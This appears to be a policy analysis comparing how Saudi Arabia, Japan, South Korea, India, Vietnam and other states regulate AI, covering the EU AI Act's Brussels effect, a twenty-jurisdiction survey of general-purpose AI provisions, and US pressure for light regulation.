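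Saudi Arabia's central AI body, the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA), leads the national AI strategy, publishes guidance and enforces the data-protection law. It issued AI ethics principles in 2023 and added a Responsible AI Policy and a risk framework in 2026. Several websites list fines and thresholds under the 2026 documents without citing a provision that sets them, so those figures are unconfirmed.

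The data-protection law gives SDAIA a firmer basis for penalties. Most violations can bring a fine of up to 5 million riyals (about $1.3 million), which can double for repeat offences. The law applies to AI companies that misuse personal data, but it does not require a general safety check before they sell a model.

Saudi Arabia's 2025 draft Global AI Hub Law deals with data hosting and is not a counterpart to the EU AI Act, despite its name. It would let foreign governments and companies keep data in Saudi data centres under another country's law. This is meant to attract customers who would otherwise worry about Saudi jurisdiction over their data.

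### Is promotion first a good choice?

Governments that put promotion first hope to attract investment. Singapore's budget and the UAE's growth target show what those governments plan, but they are little evidence of whether avoiding an AI law helps. South Korea supports its AI industry under a binding law. A better argument for avoiding such a law is that legal uncertainty is expensive. Korean companies still face uncertainty over their internal systems, whereas a company that misreads Japan's guidelines will at worst receive advice and some bad publicity.

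The shortage of qualified regulators is a stronger reason. A central bank already has inspectors, knows the companies it supervises and can act without waiting for parliament. But it can regulate only those companies, and its existing reporting rules may miss problems specific to AI. Schwab and colleagues point out that an AI failure may go unreported if it causes no data breach, service outage or suspicious transaction. A lending model that turns down reliable borrowers could run for years without causing any of these.

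Guidance is also easier to change than law. Japan adopted two basic plans within eight months, and Singapore could publish advice on AI agents without passing a law, while the EU needed a vote in Parliament to postpone its high-risk rules. In *For the Future of AI Governance, Look to Asia*, Haggard and McKinney (2026) see Japan's approach as a serious experiment in governing through institutions, and note that Japan's AI Safety Institute now tests frontier models. But the institute cannot force a developer to fix the problems it finds.

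Critics mainly worry that people harmed by AI have little chance of redress. Japan's Act, for example, has no equivalent of the EU's forthcoming right to an explanation. India responds that existing law already provides remedies. Those remedies work better for a victim who recognises a deepfake of herself than for a job applicant who never learns that software rejected her.

Voluntary rules can also put careful companies at a disadvantage. Members of Japan's working group worried that domestic companies would carry most of the burden if the state could not enforce new duties abroad. Guidance has the same problem if Japanese firms treat it as binding and foreign firms don't. Including foreign providers in the planned law would partly address this, but Japan would still need a way to enforce it against them. India has more leverage over platforms, because even a large foreign platform needs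 safe harbour to operate there.

Informal pressure also gives officials a lot of discretion. A Japanese supplier that loses business because of a ministry's hint may have no formal decision to appeal against. Supporters reply that specialist regulators understand their industries better than parliament does. An expert on Chile whom Schwab and colleagues interviewed made that argument, but conceded that the approach is less democratic. Japan's planned amendment could reduce the problem for the most capable models, since a company would receive a formal order before facing a penalty for disobeying it. For hiring, lending and most other uses of AI, Japanese companies would still have to work out how seriously to take the guidance.

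## Whether EU rules or US pressure shape these choices

A country without an AI law may still get EU rules if the companies that sell there apply them everywhere. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) explained when a company would do this and predicted which parts of the EU AI Act would spread beyond the EU, two years before the Act entered into force.

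### When a firm takes EU rules abroad

The Seoul company that sells CV-screening software must first decide whether to stay in Europe. If it earns €3 million a year there and EU compliance would cost €1 million, it would stay. A smaller rival that earns €500,000 there would leave, and the Act would then have no influence on what it sells elsewhere. The decision depends on the size of the EU market and on how customers react to higher prices. If German employers drop the software when the price rises, the Seoul company would earn less than €3 million and have less reason to stay.

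A company that stays in the EU market must decide which version of its product to sell in Jakarta and Osaka. Suppose a separate version without the EU features would cost €300,000 a year to build and maintain, while selling the EU version in Asia would lose €100,000 in sales because it is slower or more expensive. Selling the EU version everywhere is cheaper, so job applicants in Jakarta get software that logs its decisions and lets a person override them. If the figures were reversed, the company would keep two versions and include the EU features only in Europe.

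Separate versions are most expensive when EU rules change something basic early in development, because the company then has to maintain two sets of technology. Siegmann and Anderljung call this "early forking". They add that EU rules can spread only if they are stricter than other countries' rules and EU regulators are able to write rules companies can follow.

They expected the effect to vary by product, with it likely for medical devices, some worker-management systems and some legal software, but less likely for credit scoring and government systems, whose markets are more regional. By this reasoning, hiring software sold abroad might keep features built for EU rules, while a bank's loan-screening model would not. They also estimated that high-risk products made up only 5–15% of the EU's AI market. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, also from 2022, predicted a more limited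 Brussels effect.

Nobody can yet test the forecast for high-risk AI, because those duties have not started. For general-purpose models, the Commission has had enforcement powers only since August 2026. It can demand information, gain access to models and order recalls, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice*. A month later, the law firm Slaughter and May (2026) found that many of the issues that matter most to AI providers were still unclear. A company that does not know what the EU requires is unlikely to have built those requirements into its products for Asia.

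### Does the model change, or only the paperwork?

Much of the argument is now about the cost of keeping separate versions. *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) describes how a frontier developer's compliance team must choose whether to prepare a package of evidence for Europe alone or one that regulators elsewhere can also use.

In a later article, summarised by Schwab and colleagues, Christoph argued that it is cheap to prepare a compliance package for Europe alone. The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, made firms rebuild the systems that collect and store data, so keeping a weaker system for other countries made little economic sense. An AI provider, by contrast, can offer the same model everywhere and change the documents that come with it, giving a German customer a full risk assessment and an Indonesian customer the legal minimum.

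The Seoul company can easily leave out the EU declaration and database entry when it sells in Jakarta, but logging, human override and corrected training data are part of the product and take work to remove.

Iradukunda, writing for the ILINA Program in 2025, reached the opposite conclusion about general-purpose models, as Schwab and colleagues also report. Iradukunda expected the EU's code of practice to become a global baseline for the companies that sign it, because its safety measures apply to the model itself and customising a model for each market is expensive.

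The two disagree less than this suggests, because Christoph makes an exception for frontier models. If EU rules forced developers to change those models, the changes could spread beyond the EU, provided the EU specified them early enough.

Iradukunda's argument is strongest for testing and security. If a developer tests whether a model helps people make biological weapons and then retrains it to refuse, users in Riyadh get the same safer model as users in Rome. A developer also can't protect a model against theft only in Europe. But it can switch on a filter between the model and its users in one region and not in another. The developer sends its safety report to the EU's AI Office, so the Saudi regulator may never see it.

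Christoph's remedy is a standard summary of each safety evaluation. It would state which model version the evaluators tested, their level of access, their methods and the hazards they covered. A regulator in Tokyo could then decide whether the evidence was good enough without repeating the tests. Christoph expects this to appeal most to countries that import AI. Countries that want their own AI industry, possibly including South Korea and Japan, may prefer to build local expertise by running their own tests, even if that costs more.

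Even if frontier developers follow the code worldwide, it will be hard to credit the EU alone. A developer that publishes one safety framework for all its users may do so because California and New York require one.

### Has anyone copied the Act?

Siegmann and Anderljung also expected other governments to write EU-like rules into law. A government might do so because it admires the Act, encounters its ideas in international negotiations, or wants easier trade with Europe. Its exporters might also already comply with the Act and want the same rules at home.

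The Act has inspired few similar laws so far, according to Anda Bologa of the think tank CEPA. Bologa names Peru as the exception, but analysts doubt that it can enforce its laws. Canada and Brazil had drafted similar laws but not passed them. Bologa blames the Act's complexity and the cost of complying before a product reaches the market. Most governments also agree that privacy needs protection, but many see more benefit than risk in AI.

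Bologa's survey leaves out China, Vietnam and Taiwan. Whether its conclusion holds for Asia depends on what counts as copying the EU Act. South Korea, Vietnam and Taiwan have not copied the whole Act, but all three have adopted its most recognisable idea, sorting AI by risk, which is more influence than the survey suggests.

The Brussels effect does not explain China's AI rules well. Three of China's four main sets of AI rules were in force before the EU Act, and they centre on controlling content. Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, treats China's approach as a separate model, not an addition to the EU framework. Siegmann and Anderljung had expected China to borrow more from the EU than the US would, though they noted that China's early rules left less room for borrowing.

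Because the EU Act applies to foreign firms, it can also make a national law seem unnecessary. Switzerland has no general AI law, and the experts who reviewed its entry for Schwab and colleagues attributed this to its reliance on the EU Act's reach. This conflicts with the idea that companies already complying with the Act will push for matching rules at home.

*Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) offers a different explanation of how AI rules spread. When nobody knows which rules work, governments watch one another, copy selectively and revise their rules. In this account, the EU is one source of ideas among several and also learns from others.

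Much of what Asian governments have done fits this account. South Korea combined EU-style tiers with California's compute threshold, Japan's working group considered both the European and Californian thresholds, and ASEAN took most of its guide from Singapore.

But Crum also expects governments to learn from results. Few results exist while the EU's high-risk rules and most Korean penalties are on hold, so for now governments are mostly learning from each other's drafts.

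### How similar have the rules become?

The most detailed count comes from Schwab and colleagues, who studied twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that influence how AI is used but host no frontier model developer. In June and July 2026, five researchers read the original laws, guidance, strategies and bills. They recorded individual provisions on general-purpose AI in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, testing models or checking claims about them, prohibiting and monitoring dangerous uses, and reporting serious incidents. Outside experts checked the findings for each jurisdiction.

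Jurisdictions have converged much more on the topics they cover than on whether their provisions are legally binding. Eleven covered all four areas, although France and Germany did so only through EU law. Of the 382 provisions, 85 (22%) were in binding law, including 26 in the EU, 18 in Brazil, 12 in the UK and 8 in South Korea. Ten jurisdictions had no binding provisions of their own.

| Jurisdiction | Provisions on general-purpose AI | In binding law |
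|---|---|---|
| UK | 44 | 12 |
| UAE | 32 | 2 |
| Japan | 25 | 0 |
| India | 20 | 1 |
| South Korea | 16 | 8 |

The UAE has twice as many provisions as South Korea, but only two are binding, a quarter of South Korea's number, and both apply only in Dubai's financial free zone. Schwab and colleagues consider South Korea as different from Japan and Singapore as those two are from the EU.

Rules that look alike can also cover different models. The EU and South Korea are the only jurisdictions in the study that use a compute threshold to decide which models face extra duties. In the EU, any model that crosses the threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk. South Korea's threshold is higher, and a model must also meet two other conditions. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore be presumed to pose systemic risk in the EU but fall outside the Korean category.

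The study appears to contradict itself about South Korea. Its summary states that no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires model developers to evaluate their models, but its chapter on evaluation lists Article 30 of the Korean Act as a binding provision that applies to developers.

The wording of Article 30 largely explains this. It directs companies that provide high-impact AI to try to get it verified or certified in advance, but they do not have to succeed. Bologa likewise describes outside certification as optional. The study counts the Korean duties on developers of very large models as risk assessment, not as evaluation. South Korea therefore requires some developers to assess risks, but it has no clear equivalent of the EU's duty to run adversarial tests.

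The study leaves out much of what matters for this choice. It excludes China because China hosts frontier developers, and its sample omits Saudi Arabia, Vietnam, Thailand and Indonesia. It covers only general-purpose AI, so it misses most rules on hiring or credit. It also built its categories partly from the EU Act, which makes the EU's rules look more complete. A count of similar rules cannot show who influenced whom, because two governments may have taken the same idea from the OECD or the G7's code of conduct for AI developers.

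### What Washington has asked for

The Trump administration has openly pressed other governments to regulate AI lightly. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it proposes to export American chips, models, software and standards to countries that join a US-led AI alliance. It also directs officials to promote pro-innovation rules in international bodies, and criticises existing efforts there for favouring burdensome regulation. Crum notes that the US refused to sign the Paris AI summit declaration earlier that year.

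American agreements with Asian governments are less specific. The technology agreements that Washington signed with Japan and South Korea in October 2025 call for cooperation on pro-innovation AI policy. In a joint fact sheet the following month, South Korea promised that its laws on digital services would not discriminate against US companies or create unnecessary barriers for them. The fact sheet mentions network fees and online-platform rules, but not the AI Basic Act.

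American industry has made more specific requests. The lobby group CCIA, for example, asked South Korea to separate the duties of developers and deployers, but did not get what it wanted in the final rules.

### Did the pressure change any laws?

By mid-2025 the European Commission was itself considering a pause in the AI Act. Crum attributes this to American pressure combined with similar demands from European companies and politicians. CEPA's *The Washington Effect* adds that the new Commission had taken office promising simpler rules and more competitiveness. The technical standards were also late. Any of these could have caused some delay, so the American share is impossible to measure. The Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, goes further in *Is Geopolitics Reversing the Brussels Effect* (2025), arguing that geopolitics seems to have reversed the Brussels effect.

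South Korea's parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, a month before President Trump returned to office. The act already capped fines at 30 million won and left out the EU's bans, so Trump's second administration cannot have caused either choice.

The Korean decision to postpone fines came later, while Seoul and Washington were negotiating over trade, so American pressure may have contributed. But nearly all the Korean startups surveyed in December 2025 felt unready to comply, and the ministry had good reason to listen to them because it wanted to promote AI. Neither the technology agreement nor the fact sheet included a request for the postponement.

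Japan's light approach also predates Trump's return, since the expert panel recommended it in December 2024. Japan now plans penalties for providers of the most capable models, including foreign companies, even though the US president still opposes regulation. This suggests that American wishes don't decide Japanese policy. The plan would still leave most companies alone, which makes it easier for Washington to accept than a law like the EU's.

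Vietnam is the clearest example of a state regulating AI despite US pressure. In December 2025, while negotiating a trade agreement with the US, it passed a risk-based AI law covering the whole economy. American pressure may have made the law milder.

The Gulf states had also chosen soft law before their largest chip deals with the US. The UAE published AI ethics principles in 2022, and Saudi Arabia in 2023. In May 2025 the UAE and the US announced a five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. The UAE promised to bring its national-security rules closer to America's and to stop US technology from reaching unauthorised users. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 of the UAE and Humain of Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips, provided they met security and reporting conditions.

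Those conditions are meant to control who can use the chips, and they don't protect job applicants whom software has wrongly rejected. A Gulf data-centre company can therefore face stricter duties under an American export licence than under its own country's AI policy. Washington can also cut off access to models, as it did with Mythos and Fable in June 2026.
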